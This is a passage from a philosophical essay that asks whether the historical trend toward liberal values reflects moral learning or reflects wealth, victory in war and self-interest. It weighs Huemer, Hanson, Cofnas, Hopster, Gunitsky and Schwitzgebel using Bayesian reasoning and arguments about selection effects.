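| Huemer | Slow, because each generation moves a short way | Reforms close to existing norms come first, with educated reformers in the lead | Occasional, when bias or interest outweighs insight |
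| Singer | Faster when people have to justify themselves to outsiders | From nearby groups to more distant ones | Rare once the arguments are widely known |
| Railton | Fast when an excluded group can organise, otherwise slow | Groups with power before groups without it | Common, when the powerful no longer need to fear unrest |
| Luco | Faster when people form movements around shared problems | People who depend on one another before strangers | Likely when cooperation breaks down |
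| Arvan | Over generations, as the costs of oppression grow | Practices that provoke costly resistance come first | Likely when oppression becomes cheap |

Railton expects early agreement where nearly everyone can harm everyone else and the benefits of restraint are obvious, as with rules against aggression, theft and breaking promises. He expects later and less stable progress where power is very unequal, and gives slavery, authoritarian government, caste and gender inequality as examples. This fits the record quite well, since societies had rules against killing and stealing from their own members long before they had doubts about slavery.

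Children and future generations are harder for him to explain because they can't organise. He suggests that others come to treat these groups' interests as part of their own. That is plausible for children, whose parents love them, but his explanation then no longer relies only on pressure from the excluded. Singer's account explains such cases more easily, since an argument about suffering applies to a being whether or not it can protest.

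Reversals favour Railton's account over Huemer's, because Railton expects at most "an uneven secular trend" (a long-run tendency with many interruptions), and only under some circumstances. Under others he expects the opposite. New World plantation slavery, one of the most brutal systems in history, appeared late and lasted for hundreds of years. If moral insight had been building up, Europeans should have been less willing to create such a system in 1600 than in 1300. Huemer could reply that the profits were large enough to overwhelm a weak moral sense. That may be true, but then interests can control the direction of moral change for centuries.

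### Would rational learning produce a trend?

In *Testing Moral Progress*, Hanson disputes that a steady trend is a sign of learning. He says that if people learn rationally, their expectations should follow a random walk. Someone who expects to be more confident of a claim tomorrow already has a reason to be more confident today, so rational people can't predict which way their own beliefs will move.

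Suppose someone has a credence (degree of belief) of 0.5 that slavery is wrong. She then receives one signal, perhaps an argument or an experience, that points to the right answer 60% of the time. By Bayes' rule, her credence rises to 0.6 if the signal indicates slavery is wrong and falls to 0.4 if it indicates slavery is acceptable.

| | If slavery is wrong | If slavery is acceptable |
|---|---|---|
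| Chance that her credence rises to 0.6 | 60% | 40% |
| Chance that her credence falls to 0.4 | 40% | 60% |
| Expected credence | 0.52 | 0.48 |

Before the signal, she thinks the two columns equally likely, so her expected credence is the average of 0.52 and 0.48, or 0.50, and she expects no change overall. But if slavery is in fact wrong, her expected credence is 0.52, so an observer who already knows that slavery is wrong should expect her credence to rise.

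The result is general. Let *p* be the present credence in a claim and *q* the credence after some piece of evidence *e*. For each possible *e*, Bayes' rule makes *q* equal to P(claim and *e*) ÷ P(*e*). Averaging over everything that might happen gives

expected *q* = Σ P(*e*) × *q* = Σ P(claim and *e*) = *p*

If the claim is true, each *e* has probability P(*e*) × *q* ÷ *p* instead of P(*e*). The average then becomes

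expected *q*, given that the claim is true = (average of *q*²) ÷ *p* = *p* + (variance of *q*) ÷ *p*

The variance is never negative, and it is above zero whenever the evidence could change the person's mind. In the example it is 0.01, and dividing that by 0.5 gives the rise of 0.02.

Hanson is therefore right about what learners should expect, but his conclusion doesn't follow for someone who holds that the liberal claims are true. On Huemer's hypothesis they are true, so learning should produce a trend toward them. The drawback, as already mentioned, is that Huemer has to assume which values are true to predict the direction of the trend.

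The objection still has some force when the learners can see the trend. By 1900, anyone who knew the history of the previous two centuries could see where opinion was heading. A rational person who thought this movement was a discovery of moral truth should have adopted the expected later views at once, but most people did not. Huemer can explain this because, in his account, people stay close to their culture's norms and respond too little to good reasons. However, people who change their minds slowly will also drift steadily under any other lasting influence, such as growing wealth, so the steadiness of the trend is little evidence that they were learning.

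### Slow spread through a population

A society's average opinion can change steadily even if no individual's does. Suppose 1% of people believe that slavery is wrong, and as the idea spreads, the odds that a randomly chosen person agrees double every 25 years. The share of believers will be about 14% after one century, 72% after two and 98% after three. Each person might change their mind suddenly, or grow up with the new view, while the average rises smoothly for three hundred years.

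This answers much of Hanson's objection, since a few people could make a discovery quickly and the rest could take centuries to accept it. It also fits Huemer's remark that people today learn from their culture that slavery is wrong, just as they learn the age of the Earth from experts, instead of each working it out for themselves. But false beliefs can spread along the same curve. The spread is evidence of truth only if true moral ideas spread more easily than false ones, and a smooth trend can't show that they do.

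### Information and geography

Hanson also predicts that moral learning should change beliefs at a rate that tracks the arrival of relevant information, and that the change should be worldwide, since people can learn from each other.

The first prediction needs a correction, because a steady supply of information can produce a long period of little visible change followed by a rapid shift. Suppose someone starts with 1% credence in a true claim and keeps receiving independent signals that are each right 60% of the time. She will typically need about 30 signals to reach 10%, but only about 27 more to reach 50% and another 27 to reach 90%.

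This effect is too small to explain the actual record. Going from 1% to 99% takes about 113 signals, and the fast part between 10% and 90% takes nearly half of them. If the signals had arrived evenly over five thousand years, the fast part would have lasted about 2,400 years, but abolition took about 200. Sauer similarly objects that reasoning alone can't explain why the changes came so late, because people have long been able to reason and influential people have long argued against bias.

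If moral learning happened, something must have sped it up. Printing, schools and easier travel are reasonable candidates, since they let people encounter more arguments and more outsiders. But they spread along with wealth and state power, so it is hard to attribute the faster change to information alone. Railton's account explains the speed-up more easily because his mechanism depends on when excluded groups could organise, not on how much people had thought about morality.

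Hanson's second prediction is that learning might explain changes in the world's average moral beliefs but not much of the difference between societies at any one time. The legal abolition of slavery fits this prediction, since it eventually reached every country. Attitudes to sex, family and obedience fit it poorly, because countries have grown further apart on them in an era of mass communication.

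Railton offers realists a reply to the objection that moral disagreement persists. Some cultures don't accept the scientific view of the world and don't seem to be moving toward it, yet nobody takes this as an argument against scientific facts. People may discover the truth only through certain practices in certain circumstances. The reply is fair, but in science one can usually say which evidence or methods a group lacks. In the surveys, Australians came to put less weight on obedience in children, while Pakistanis came to put more. Anyone who explains this by moral learning has to say what the Australians learned that the Pakistanis did not.

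## How victory, imitation and prosperity would produce the record

Australia is a much richer country than Pakistan. If wealth changes what parents want from their children, it could explain why parents in the two countries want different things, without assuming that Australians learned something Pakistanis did not. The prosperity and self-interest hypothesis explains moral change in this way, while the selection and victory hypothesis explains it by which societies prevailed. Neither requires that anyone detected a moral truth, so the better they explain the historical record, the less that record supports convergence among all minds.

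### Competition between groups

Some societies have norms that help them feed more people, raise bigger armies or stay united under attack. These societies tend to conquer their neighbours, outgrow them or attract imitators, which makes their norms more common. Researchers call this cultural group selection. It resembles natural selection, but it can work much faster because people pass on norms by teaching and copying rather than through genes. It can also spread norms that make most people's lives worse.

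Farming may have spread because farming societies overpowered their neighbours. In *A debunking explanation for moral progress* (2019), Cofnas describes how the first farming societies, about 10,000 years ago, quickly exterminated or absorbed the mobile foragers they met. The average early farmer was probably worse off than a forager in many ways, but farming supported far more people, and its surplus fed soldiers, toolmakers and officials. Larger and better organised farming societies then defeated smaller ones.

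Cofnas draws on Peter Turchin's mathematical models, which suggest that, under some realistic assumptions, this competition was bound to produce ever larger societies and eventually huge empires. Turchin and Sergey Gavrilets also studied six historical empires and found that each tenfold increase in population came with another level of hierarchy. Six empires are a small sample, and the number of ranks in a state is only a rough guide to what its people valued. Still, if this account of farming is right, farming took over most of the world without giving farmers better lives.

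It is also a problem for the selection and victory hypothesis. For most of the last ten thousand years, competition seems to have favoured hierarchy and militarism, so the hypothesis needs an account of why liberal societies started winning. Perhaps industrial economies run better on educated wage earners than on serfs. Moorhouse and MacAskill suggest in Forethought's essay that liberal and egalitarian societies may do better economically in post-industrial conditions. These are reasonable guesses, but someone in 1700 who knew only that victory spreads values could not have predicted which values would spread. Huemer's hypothesis has a similar gap, because it predicts a liberal trend only if liberal values are the true ones.

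The selection hypothesis makes firmer predictions about the pattern of change. Values should shift in clusters after wars and other upheavals in power, and follow the borders of empires and alliances. Illiberal values should spread just as readily when illiberal states are ahead.

### Waves of democracy, fascism and communism

The twentieth century is a good test of that last prediction, because democratic, fascist and communist states all rose rapidly at times. In *From Shocks to Waves* (2014), the political scientist Seva Gunitsky argues that abrupt shifts of power among the leading states, which he calls hegemonic shocks, set off waves of all three kinds of regime.

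His later book, *Aftershocks*, describes three ways in which a shock changes governments elsewhere. The first is coercion. Just after a great victory, occupying another country is easier and seems more legitimate, so the winner can impose its own system, as the Soviet Union did in Eastern Europe after 1945. The second is inducement. A rising power can offer trade, aid and diplomatic support, which change what local politicians stand to gain from reform. The third is emulation. Foreigners see which regimes cope in a crisis and copy them. Gunitsky adds that winning regimes "become morally appealing simply by virtue of their triumph in a tense struggle". If so, victory can change people's values as well as their institutions.

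The article's statistical supplement, *Robustness Checks*, covers 1900 to 2000. One set of models compares countries mainly with themselves over time. It estimates how a country's democracy score, on a scale from −10 to 10, varies with the average yearly change in a leading state's share of power over the previous five years. The models also control for income, economic growth, neighbouring regimes and the country's political history.

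| Leading state | Estimated effect of a growing share of power on democracy scores | Standard error | Observations |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | +11.7 | 1.8 | 6,945 |
| Nazi Germany | −31.1 | 12.5 | 521 |
| Soviet Union | −23.7 | 4.4 | 5,830 |

As the selection hypothesis predicts, democracy scores rose when the United States gained power and fell when Nazi Germany or the Soviet Union gained it. But the effects are smaller than they look. If the shares of power run from 0 to 1, as the size of the estimates suggests, an American gain of two percentage points a year for five years goes with a rise of only about 0.23 points in the average country's score. Since most countries keep their regime in most years, a handful of large changes could produce such an average. The German estimate is also much less reliable than the others, because it uses far fewer observations and stops being statistically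 significant when the model includes each country's score from the year before.

The history fits the numbers fairly well. In *From the Spring of Nations to the Arab Spring* (2014), Gunitsky lists the democratic waves that followed the two world wars and the Soviet collapse. After the First World War, more than a dozen new European states adopted institutions such as parliaments, civil liberties and universal suffrage. Each wave later receded, at least in part. Gunitsky compares the waves to stock market bubbles because outside pressure pushes countries into democracy before they have the conditions to sustain it.

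He also borrows an example from the sociologist Max Weber. When people on a street all open their umbrellas at once, each may be reacting to the rain, or some may be copying others. Countries that became democratic together may likewise have responded to the same shift in power or followed their neighbours. In either case, a dozen new democracies would not be a dozen independent discoveries that democracy is right.

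The main doubt is about which way causation runs. In *Roundtable, Volume X, No. 22* (Hyde, Edelstein and colleagues, 2019), which covers Gunitsky's book and his reply to reviewers, the reviewer Kyle Lascurettes points out that the Soviet Union was still ahead of the United States in the mid-1980s on the index of national power that Gunitsky uses. It lost most of its power between 1990 and 1992, partly because it had let Eastern Europe go, so the change of regimes may have caused the loss of power in this case. Gunitsky accepts that reforms inside the Soviet Union started the shock, but says it affected other countries in similar ways to earlier shocks. That is a fair defence of his theory of how waves spread, but it doesn't explain why Soviet leaders changed course, and a change of values could be part of the reason.

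### When pressure changes beliefs

It is harder to show that outside power changed people's beliefs than that it changed their government. Moorhouse and MacAskill give post-war Germany and Japan as examples of changed beliefs. Both countries fought the Second World War under authoritarian governments, lost, and came to embrace democratic values after the victors occupied them.

After 1945, western Germany became a democracy and eastern Germany a communist state because different armies had occupied them, although people on both sides had previously lived under the same governments. The eastern regime collapsed soon after the Soviet Union stopped using force to protect its allies, while the western one survived and absorbed the east. Victory alone doesn't explain why only the western state survived. West Germans were much richer by then, which fits the prosperity hypothesis, and most people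 dislike living under a secret police, whatever moral theory they hold.

The Mormon case is smaller but shows more clearly how belief can follow power. In the nineteenth century, polygamy was a defining and religiously approved practice of the Mormon Church. The US government put heavy pressure on the Church to end it, and in 1890 the Church's president, Wilford Woodruff, announced a revelation that Mormons should give it up. Most Mormons now disapprove of polygamy. A likely sequence is that pressure changed the rule, the rule changed what people did, and later generations grew up without the practice and came to think it wrong.

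Their disapproval is no less sincere for having started this way. A survey today would find that Mormons and other Americans largely agree about polygamy, and someone who didn't know the history might think the two groups had reasoned their way to the same view. Moorhouse and MacAskill think milder pressure of the same kind is constant. People with very unusual moral views risk disapproval and find it harder to cooperate or trade, and groups with very different values are more likely to fight. Globalisation may have strengthened these incentives to conform.

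Moorhouse and MacAskill mention each of these cases only briefly and don't compare them with cases where pressure failed, such as Afghanistan, which did not become a lasting democracy despite twenty years of American-led occupation. Pressure also explains how a value spreads from the strong to the weak, but not how the strong came to hold it. For example, someone had to believe in democracy before American armies could spread it. Reflection could therefore have produced liberal values in a few places, and power could have spread them to the rest.

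### Would another winner have spread other values?

If victory spreads values, a different victor might have spread different ones. Moorhouse and MacAskill suggest that modern values might be less individualistic if the industrial revolution had happened in China, and much more authoritarian if Germany had won the Second World War or the Soviet Union had won the Cold War. In his reply to Hyde and colleagues, Gunitsky similarly attributes democracy's success to "extremely unusual circumstances". Two democratic superpowers rose in turn, and both were partly sheltered from the threats that other great powers faced.

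The German example is the most persuasive. Nazi ideology opposed almost everything on Huemer's list, and it had foreign admirers in the 1930s, when Germany's economy was recovering and many people blamed the Great Depression on the American system. A Soviet victory would probably have changed less. The Soviet Union claimed to support equality between the sexes and opposed the European colonial empires, so some items on the list might have survived while democracy and individual rights did not. The Chinese example is the hardest to judge, because industrial wealth might have made China more individualistic too.

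There are several reasons to doubt that the outcome was mostly luck. A state that sets out to conquer and enslave its neighbours gives them a strong reason to unite against it, so Germany's defeat was partly a result of its values. Lascurettes points out in the roundtable that Gunitsky himself ends his book by crediting democracy with a "seemingly boundless capacity to adapt" by borrowing the best features of its rivals. This fits poorly with a theory that regimes spread because their sponsors are powerful, whatever the regimes are like. Cofnas goes furthest, arguing that societies' movement toward liberalism is no accident because the push for it comes from inside every human society.

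Nobody can rerun the twentieth century to settle this dispute, but it does affect the likelihoods. Suppose three powers had equal chances of dominating the modern world and only one of them would have spread liberal values. The probability of a liberal trend under the selection hypothesis would then be about one third. If liberal societies have a lasting advantage in war and trade, the probability could be 80%. So the more history depended on chance, the worse the selection hypothesis predicts the trend that happened.

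A defender can avoid this penalty by describing the evidence as a trend toward the winners' values, whatever they were, which selection would almost certainly produce. Whether that description is fair depends partly on how much it matters that the people judging the record today inherited those values.

### Richer countries and their values

In *Testing Moral Progress*, Hanson offers wealth as an alternative explanation to moral learning. He reports that one of the two main factors on which national values differ is strongly correlated with average national wealth and covers many of the values Huemer wants to explain. The correlation holds across countries at any given time and within countries as they grow richer, and a country whose wealth jumps unusually fast also shows an unusual jump in the factor.

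The third pattern is the most useful, because a steady rise in both wealth and liberal values could easily have some other cause, such as education. Hanson gives no figures for this pattern, however. His main argument that wealth causes the values is that most things that correlate with national wealth are results of it. Rich countries have more roads and televisions, for example, mostly because wealth pays for them rather than the reverse. But values could be an exception, since a society that protects individuals and lets them choose their work may grow faster for that reason.

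Hanson points out that a society's wealth and a person's wealth can have different effects. People who hold these values more strongly than their compatriots are no richer on average. Saving and birth rates also show this difference. Rich people save more than poor people in the same country, but rich countries don't save more than poor ones. Rich countries have much lower birth rates than poor ones, though rich and poor people within a country have about the same number of children. The rich aristocrats of the past were often oppressors, but they lived in poor societies, so they are weak evidence against the idea that these values spread when a whole society becomes rich.

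Gunitsky's models offer some independent support. In the American and Soviet versions in *Robustness Checks*, countries with higher income per person have higher democracy scores even after the models allow for shifts in world power. So wealth and victory can both matter. However, faster economic growth goes with slightly lower scores, perhaps because a boom makes any government more popular. Values may therefore not follow every rise in income.

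Other evidence fits the prosperity explanation less well. Qatar is one of the world's richest countries per person, yet it sits near the traditional and survival corner of the World Values Survey's map. Hong Kong is about as rich as Canada but much less accepting of homosexuality. Asia as a whole became far richer between 1981 and 2022, but Jackson and Medvedev found that average support for emancipative values there barely changed. Values may lag behind wealth by a generation, since people form many of them when young, but wealth alone is not enough to change them.

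Hanson argues that since wealth has to explain much of the variation anyway, we might as well let it explain all of it, and that the choice between wealth and moral learning "isn't even close". Wealth does predict the differences between countries better than worldwide moral learning does. But wealth could explain much of the variation without explaining all of it, and the Asian data suggest that something else also contributes.

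### Safety and the moral circle

A link between wealth and values is more convincing if a mechanism explains it. Hanson suggests, without insisting on it, that fear turned foragers into farmers with stricter values, and that wealth reduces the fear and lets people drift back toward forager values.

The philosophers Allen Buchanan and Russell Powell have a more developed theory, which Cofnas summarises. Strangers could be a threat to our ancestors by carrying disease, competing for food, attacking, or bringing beliefs that divided the group. They could also be an opportunity to trade or find mates. Buchanan and Powell think people evolved to respond to signs of either. Harsh conditions lead people to an exclusive morality, which gives much more weight to their own group. When life is safer and more prosperous, the same psychology produces a more inclusive morality.

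Buchanan and Powell's theory helps answer an objection of Huemer's. He doubted that evolution could have produced a gene for holding liberal beliefs in rich societies, since there were no rich societies for almost all of human history. According to the theory, ancestral groups met both dangerous and useful strangers, so a flexible response could have been an advantage long before anyone was rich. Modern prosperity then pushes that response further toward inclusion than it usually went.

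The theory predicts that concern for outsiders shrinks when people feel threatened by war, epidemics or scarcity, even if nobody has heard a new argument against equality. It explains sexism less well. Cofnas objects that men oppressed women because women had less power and men could ignore what they wanted, not because men saw them as a dangerous, disease-carrying outgroup. On that point he sides with Railton, who emphasises groups that can mobilise. Buchanan and Powell reply to Railton that concern has also grown for those who can't mobilise, such as animals. Cofnas allows that both sides may be right.

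### Majorities against domination

Cofnas's own account centres on self-interest. Most people in an oppressive society don't want to be bullied, robbed or killed for the benefit of those above them. They may put up with it because resistance is dangerous, but they often resist when they get the chance. Liberal rules protect the majority from the strong, so we don't need moral truth to explain a trend toward them.

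His account begins with early human groups, which he argues were probably like those of chimpanzees, where one male dominates the rest by force. At some point, the other men formed coalitions and stopped anyone from dominating them. The anthropologist Christopher Boehm calls this arrangement a reverse dominance hierarchy. According to Boehm's survey, every nomadic foraging society researchers have observed rejects political hierarchy, at least among men, and requires members to share the meat of large animals. Women usually had less political influence, though they were far less subjugated than women in later farming societies.

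If this is right, the liberal trend is partly a return to forager equality. Hierarchy was strong among our ape ancestors, weak among foragers and strong again after farming began, and it has now weakened again. That would undermine Huemer's view that illiberal values lasted for nearly all of history. But the evidence comes mainly from twentieth-century foragers, who may differ from prehistoric ones, and forager equality rarely extended to outsiders. In studies of such societies, warfare accounted for between 8.3% and 59% of male deaths.

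Cofnas attributes the long delay after farming to the difficulty of rebellion. A dozen foragers could restrain a bully, while peasants faced armies and police. Constant war between states also made revolution risky, because a divided country was more likely to be attacked. Progress came when ordinary people gained political power, and each success encouraged others. In 1780 Elizabeth Freeman, an enslaved woman in Massachusetts, heard a public reading of the new state constitution, which declared all men born free and equal. She sued for her freedom and won. After the French revolutionaries proclaimed the rights of man, Olympe de Gouges wrote a declaration of the rights of woman. She died in the Reign of Terror, and French women waited many years for equality.

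Cofnas argues that self-interest explains such cases better than moral insight does. If the revolutionaries had recognised a truth about equality, they should have applied it to slaves and women at once, but they stopped after securing their own rights. This is decent evidence about the revolutionaries, although Huemer also expects reformers to see only part of the truth, as Locke did when he refused to tolerate atheists.

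The present limits of liberalism also fit self-interest. Most countries now accept, at least in principle, that all citizens are equal before the law, but no mainstream politician proposes to share their country's resources with the whole world according to need. Foreigners cannot vote in American elections, and in a 2017 survey of likely American voters, 57% thought the government spent too much on foreign aid and 6% thought too little, when aid was less than 1% of the federal budget.

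Self-interest is a weaker explanation for why majorities give rights to minorities, because a majority can profit from oppressing a smaller group, as white Southerners did under segregation. Cofnas explains these cases with empathy, which people tend to feel for those they meet regularly unless fear or hatred prevents it. *Uncle Tom's Cabin*, a best-selling 1852 novel about the suffering of slaves, persuaded many readers to oppose slavery by arousing their sympathy. Cofnas also cites Shaun Nichols, who found that medieval etiquette rules against disgusting acts were much more likely than other etiquette rules to survive to the present. Nichols infers that norms last longer when breaking them upsets people. By the same logic, empathy helps preserve a rule against cruelty once a society has one.

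### Less violence and more empathy

In the remaining part of his account, Cofnas thinks people always disliked living with murder and war but could not stop them. He quotes a warrior of the Yanomamö, an Amazonian people among whom warfare caused about 42% of male deaths. The warrior said his people were tired of killing but could not trust the others. When each side fears an attack, each has a reason to strike first. A strong government removes that reason by punishing whoever attacks.

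Two comparisons support him. Among pre-Columbian skeletons, 2.7% of those from the Inca, Aztec and Maya states showed signs of violent injury, against 13.4% of those from hunter-gatherers. People probably didn't discover that killing was wrong just as they came under the rule of a state. And the American murder rate has fallen by about half since the 1990s, though Americans already disapproved of murder then. These cases show that much of the fall in killing, including some of the fall recorded in Huemer's best data, could have happened without any change in values.

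Values may have changed as a result, because people who rarely see violence become more sensitive to it. Europeans once watched executioners torture criminals to death in public. Later generations preferred public hangings, then hangings behind closed doors, and then many countries abolished the death penalty. Each step made the previous practice look barbaric. Cofnas admits that this feedback is hard to test directly, and he relies on psychological research into how repeated exposure dulls reactions. The sequence fits his account, but it also fits Huemer's idea that each generation corrects a little more of the error it inherited.

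### Why separate reforms moved together

Huemer's strongest objection to explanations like these is that unrelated causes would be unlikely to all push in the same direction. Hopster (2019), in *Explaining historical moral convergence*, replies that the changes were related.

Some reforms directly caused or encouraged others. Slavery was often a racist institution, so opposition to slavery and opposition to racism strengthened each other. Decolonisation brought new democracies. In the United States, campaigners for racial and sexual equality both appealed to rights and borrowed language and tactics that had worked before, though they did not always support each other. Countries also influenced each other. The American Revolution set an example for the French, and India's independence movement inspired many others. Governments negotiated the Universal Declaration of Human Rights of 1948 through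 the United Nations rather than arriving at it separately.

The reforms also shared background causes. Many societies became richer, healthier, better educated and more dependent on trade in the same period, and many had lived through the same world wars. Hopster cites Nigel Pleasants, who argues that people had disputed the morality of slavery long before abolition and that abolitionists succeeded only once wage labour offered a workable alternative. The war against Nazi Germany gave many countries the same reason to distrust racial ideology at the same time.

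This greatly weakens the argument from coincidence. The figure of 1 in 512 assumed that attitudes on nine topics changed independently. If mutual influence and shared causes reduce the nine to about three independent changes, the chance that all of them would be in a liberal direction is 1 in 8. Three is only an illustration, but no plausible number would make the chance as low as 1 in 512.

Hopster concedes that mutual influence is a better explanation of why reforms moved together than of why they moved in a liberal direction. He explains the direction partly by the function of moral norms. Many philosophers think norms help people cooperate, and societies with similar problems will often find similar solutions. Industry and long-distance trade bring different ethnic groups into regular contact, and equal treatment helps them work together. This is the weakest part of his answer, because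 empires and caste systems also organised cooperation among different peoples, sometimes for centuries. Cofnas's account, in which majorities want protection for themselves, explains the liberal direction better.

Huemer asks how anyone could conclude that outsiders matter as much as insiders without an intuition of moral truth. Hopster replies that people dislike being inconsistent. In an example he takes from Victor Kumar, a dog owner who condemns dog fighting but eats factory-farmed meat has to find a relevant difference between the two or change her mind. Reformers have often asked the same of people who claimed rights for themselves and denied them to others. But the dog owner could also become consistent by deciding that dog fighting is acceptable, so a dislike of inconsistency can't by itself explain why people usually extended their concern. To explain that, Hopster points to shared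 experience and the inclusion of new groups in the debate.

### What the bare trend can show

Cofnas and Hopster draw different conclusions from this. Both compare realism with antirealism, the view that there are no moral truths independent of what people think or want, or none that anyone can know. Hopster argues that the historical evidence favours antirealism. He says that realists can explain Nazi Germany only by claiming that bias badly clouded people's judgement, and that this adds little to our understanding. He also thinks realism should lead us to expect small groups of moral experts defending surprising discoveries, whereas we mostly find interest groups demanding what was due to them.

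Cofnas is more cautious, calling antirealism and liberal realism "(largely) predictively equivalent" about the trend. A realist expects liberal values to spread because people come to see that they are true, while an antirealist who accepts Cofnas's account expects them to spread because majorities want protection and because peace makes people gentler. Both expect roughly what happened, so convergence alone favours neither view.

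In Bayesian terms, the likelihood ratio is close to 1. Suppose the liberal trend is 60% likely if realism is true and 55% likely if antirealism is true. The ratio is then about 1.09, so someone who thought realism 25% likely before looking at history would think it about 27% likely afterward.

However, Cofnas built his account after the trend was known, when it is easy to design one that fits. Antirealists used to stress how much cultures disagree, so an antirealist in 1700 might have given the liberal trend a much lower probability than 55%. But Huemer's account also came afterwards, and Cofnas did not invent his main assumptions, that people resent domination and feel sympathy, to explain the trend. It is therefore fair to give the broad trend nearly the same probability on both views. Hopster's argument depends on finer details, such as the timing of the reforms and who led them, where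 the two views may predict different things.

### Wealth as an aid to moral insight

Realists can accept most of this history and still deny that it competes with their own explanation. Rich countries have better astronomy than poor ones because they can pay for telescopes and universities, which provide better evidence. Wealth might help people to see moral truths in a similar way, by giving them schooling, books and time to think. Safety might remove the fear that distorts their judgement of strangers. Huemer thinks bias is the main obstacle to moral knowledge, so he could accept Buchanan and Powell's theory as a description of how bias decreases.

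Hanson's finding about individuals is a problem for a simple version of this reply. If schooling and leisure improve moral insight, richer people should hold these values more strongly than poorer people in the same country, and according to Hanson they don't. A realist can answer that the benefit may come from shared goods, such as a free press and public debate, which reach rich and poor alike. The comparison with astronomy is also incomplete. Astronomers can show that their theories have improved by using them to predict eclipses, but it is hard to tell whether wealth removed a moral bias or added one. People in rich societies might, for example, value individual freedom mainly because they need their relatives less.

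Another reply concerns empathy. The philosopher Colin Marshall argues that empathy is one way people detect moral truth, so someone who feels for a slave is perceiving that slavery is wrong. Cofnas answers that natural selection gave animals empathy because it helped them care for relatives and trade favours, and that realists have to show why a feeling with this origin should track truth. An evolutionary origin doesn't make a faculty unreliable, since eyesight evolved too. But accurate eyesight helped our ancestors because the predators they saw were really there, while empathy would have helped them raise children whether or not there were any moral truths. Empathy does accurately detect suffering, but a realist needs the further premise that suffering is bad, whoever suffers, to reach a moral truth, and moral history can't establish that premise.

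Hopster's final objection appeals to simplicity. If wealth, pressure, imitation and consistency explain the trend, then moral truths add nothing to the explanation, and historians should leave them out. Some realists answer that moral truths look unnecessary only to someone who has already rejected realism. Hopster replies that these realists must now show what the truths explain. Simplicity is a reason to give realism a lower prior probability, but it doesn't make the record any more probable under antirealism, so it changes the prior odds and not the likelihood ratio.

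Realists can protect their view from refutation by using wealth, safety and political power to explain when and where people see moral truths. But realism then predicts nearly the same history as its rivals do, so the history no longer provides much evidence for realism.

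## Why the winners of any history would see progress

People who take hope from moral history usually mean that values became better, not just liberal. But they learned their own values from the societies whose history they are judging, so they would probably see an improvement whatever had caused the changes.

Modern Westerners are products of whatever process led to modern Western values, so it is no surprise that they prefer those values to earlier ones. As Moorhouse and MacAskill put it, "it's trivial that values have historically trended toward modern values". This is the first reason they give for doubting that past moral progress is a sign of more to come.

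In a footnote, they quote an image from the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter, in which friends stand at different points along a beach at sunset. Each sees a line of orange glints on the water running from the sun straight to their own feet, and each could feel lucky to be standing in the right place. The glints are real, but where the line ends depends on who is looking. Similarly, people looking back over history see a path that leads to their own values, and people with quite different values at the end of a different history would see a path that leads to theirs.

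In *Does the Arc of History Bend Toward Justice?*, the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel (2025) gives the sceptic's argument that anyone who accepts the mainstream moral views of their time will, almost by definition, think them closer to correct than the views they replaced. Someone raised with the values of ancient Sparta or of a Virginia plantation before the Civil War would think today's culture was the mistaken one.

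### A random walk that looks like progress

Schwitzgebel imagines that a culture's values can vary on 26 parameters, each running from −1 to +1. One society might put racial equality at +0.8 and another at −0.3. On what he calls the Random Walk Theory, these numbers drift without any overall direction, and people endorse whatever values they end up with.

A short calculation shows how much this drift can look like progress. Suppose each parameter moves up or down by 0.05 at random in each of 100 steps, and ignore the limits at −1 and +1. Measure the distance between two sets of values as the square root of the sum of the squared differences. The expected squared distance between the values at step *t* and the final values is then

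26 × 0.05² × (100 − *t*)

The table gives the square root of this figure, and of the matching figure for distance from the starting values.

| Step | Typical distance from the final values | Typical distance from the starting values |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.55 | 0 |
| 25 | 2.21 | 1.27 |
| 50 | 1.80 | 1.80 |
| 75 | 1.27 | 2.21 |
| 100 | 0 | 2.55 |

If values drift aimlessly for 100 steps, people at step 100 who judge the past by their own values will see a long approach to the truth, while people at step 0, if they could see the future, would see a long moral decline. Cold Takes' *"Moral progress" vs. the simple passage of time* reports a common objection along these lines, that future generations will judge people today as harshly as people today judge the past, and that none of this has to involve progress.

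The actual record is probably not a random walk, for the reasons Huemer gives. But those reasons are about the pattern of the changes, and people's approval of the result doesn't strengthen them. The essay *Whither Moral Progress?* similarly points out that it is easy to give examples of moral progress by pointing to disagreements between past and present, but much harder to show that the changes had a direction.

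Schwitzgebel suggests looking for what he calls magnetic values. If values really tend to improve, cultures that start far from the correct value should move toward it, with some setbacks, and those that start close should stay close. He adds that such a trend could still have a cause unrelated to morality, such as the dominance of capitalism.

### People who think the world is getting worse

The selection effect does not quite guarantee that everyone will see progress. Schwitzgebel mentions the perennial complaint that young people fall short of some imagined past ideal. *Vindicating Moral Progress* (Blog of the APA, 2021) cites international polls by YouGov and Ipsos MORI in which most people thought the world was getting worse.

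These people may still accept modern values. They may think that others live up to those values less than they used to, or they may have been thinking about the economy. Some traditions also teach people to admire the past. Confucian scholars, for instance, treated the early Zhou dynasty as a model for more than two thousand years. So we can expect people to approve of the values that prevailed, but not necessarily of how well people behave or how pleasant life is.

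History can look very different when judged by values that did not prevail. Moorhouse and MacAskill give the example of total utilitarianism, which aims for the largest possible sum of well-being. On that view, the shift to smaller families may have been an enormous loss. If American women had gone on having at least four children each, the United States would now have more than a billion people, most of them living good lives in a rich democracy. Yet few people think of the shift as a possible moral decline.

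They also point out that saying morality has got worse in some respect is often taboo, because the speaker has to defend a view that most people now reject. This matters for Huemer's remark that he can hardly think of an issue on which attitudes have become less liberal. He was looking for illiberal changes, which are easier to identify than losses by some unfamiliar standard. But anyone who lists *moral improvements* today will tend to leave out changes that only the losing side would have counted as losses.

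### Eddington's fishing net

The astronomer Arthur Eddington imagined a scientist who studies sea life using a net with a two-inch mesh. The scientist concludes from his catch that no sea creature is less than two inches long. This is a mistake, because smaller creatures would have slipped through the net.

Suppose the scientist catches ten fish and all of them are long. If half the fish in the sea were short, and if the net caught fish of every size equally well, the chance of this would be 1 in 1,024. If there were no short fish, it would be certain. The catch would then favour "no short fish" by a ratio of 1,024. But with the real net, ten long fish are certain under either hypothesis, so the ratio is 1. The general rule is to calculate a likelihood as

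P(observation | hypothesis, and the way the observation was made)

Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, warns against applying the analogy too quickly. Suppose someone had designed the net to catch every fish in a particular pond. Its wide mesh would be good evidence that the pond had no small fish, even though the net could never have caught one. So it isn't enough to show that an observation could not have come out differently; we also have to consider what we can infer from the net.

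People judge the moral past by the standards they hold now, so those standards determine which changes look like progress. If people came to hold liberal standards because they had detected moral truth, then their holding them would be evidence about what is morally true. But the argument from history is supposed to establish that people came to hold them in this way, so it can't assume that they did.

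### Five value systems and one winner

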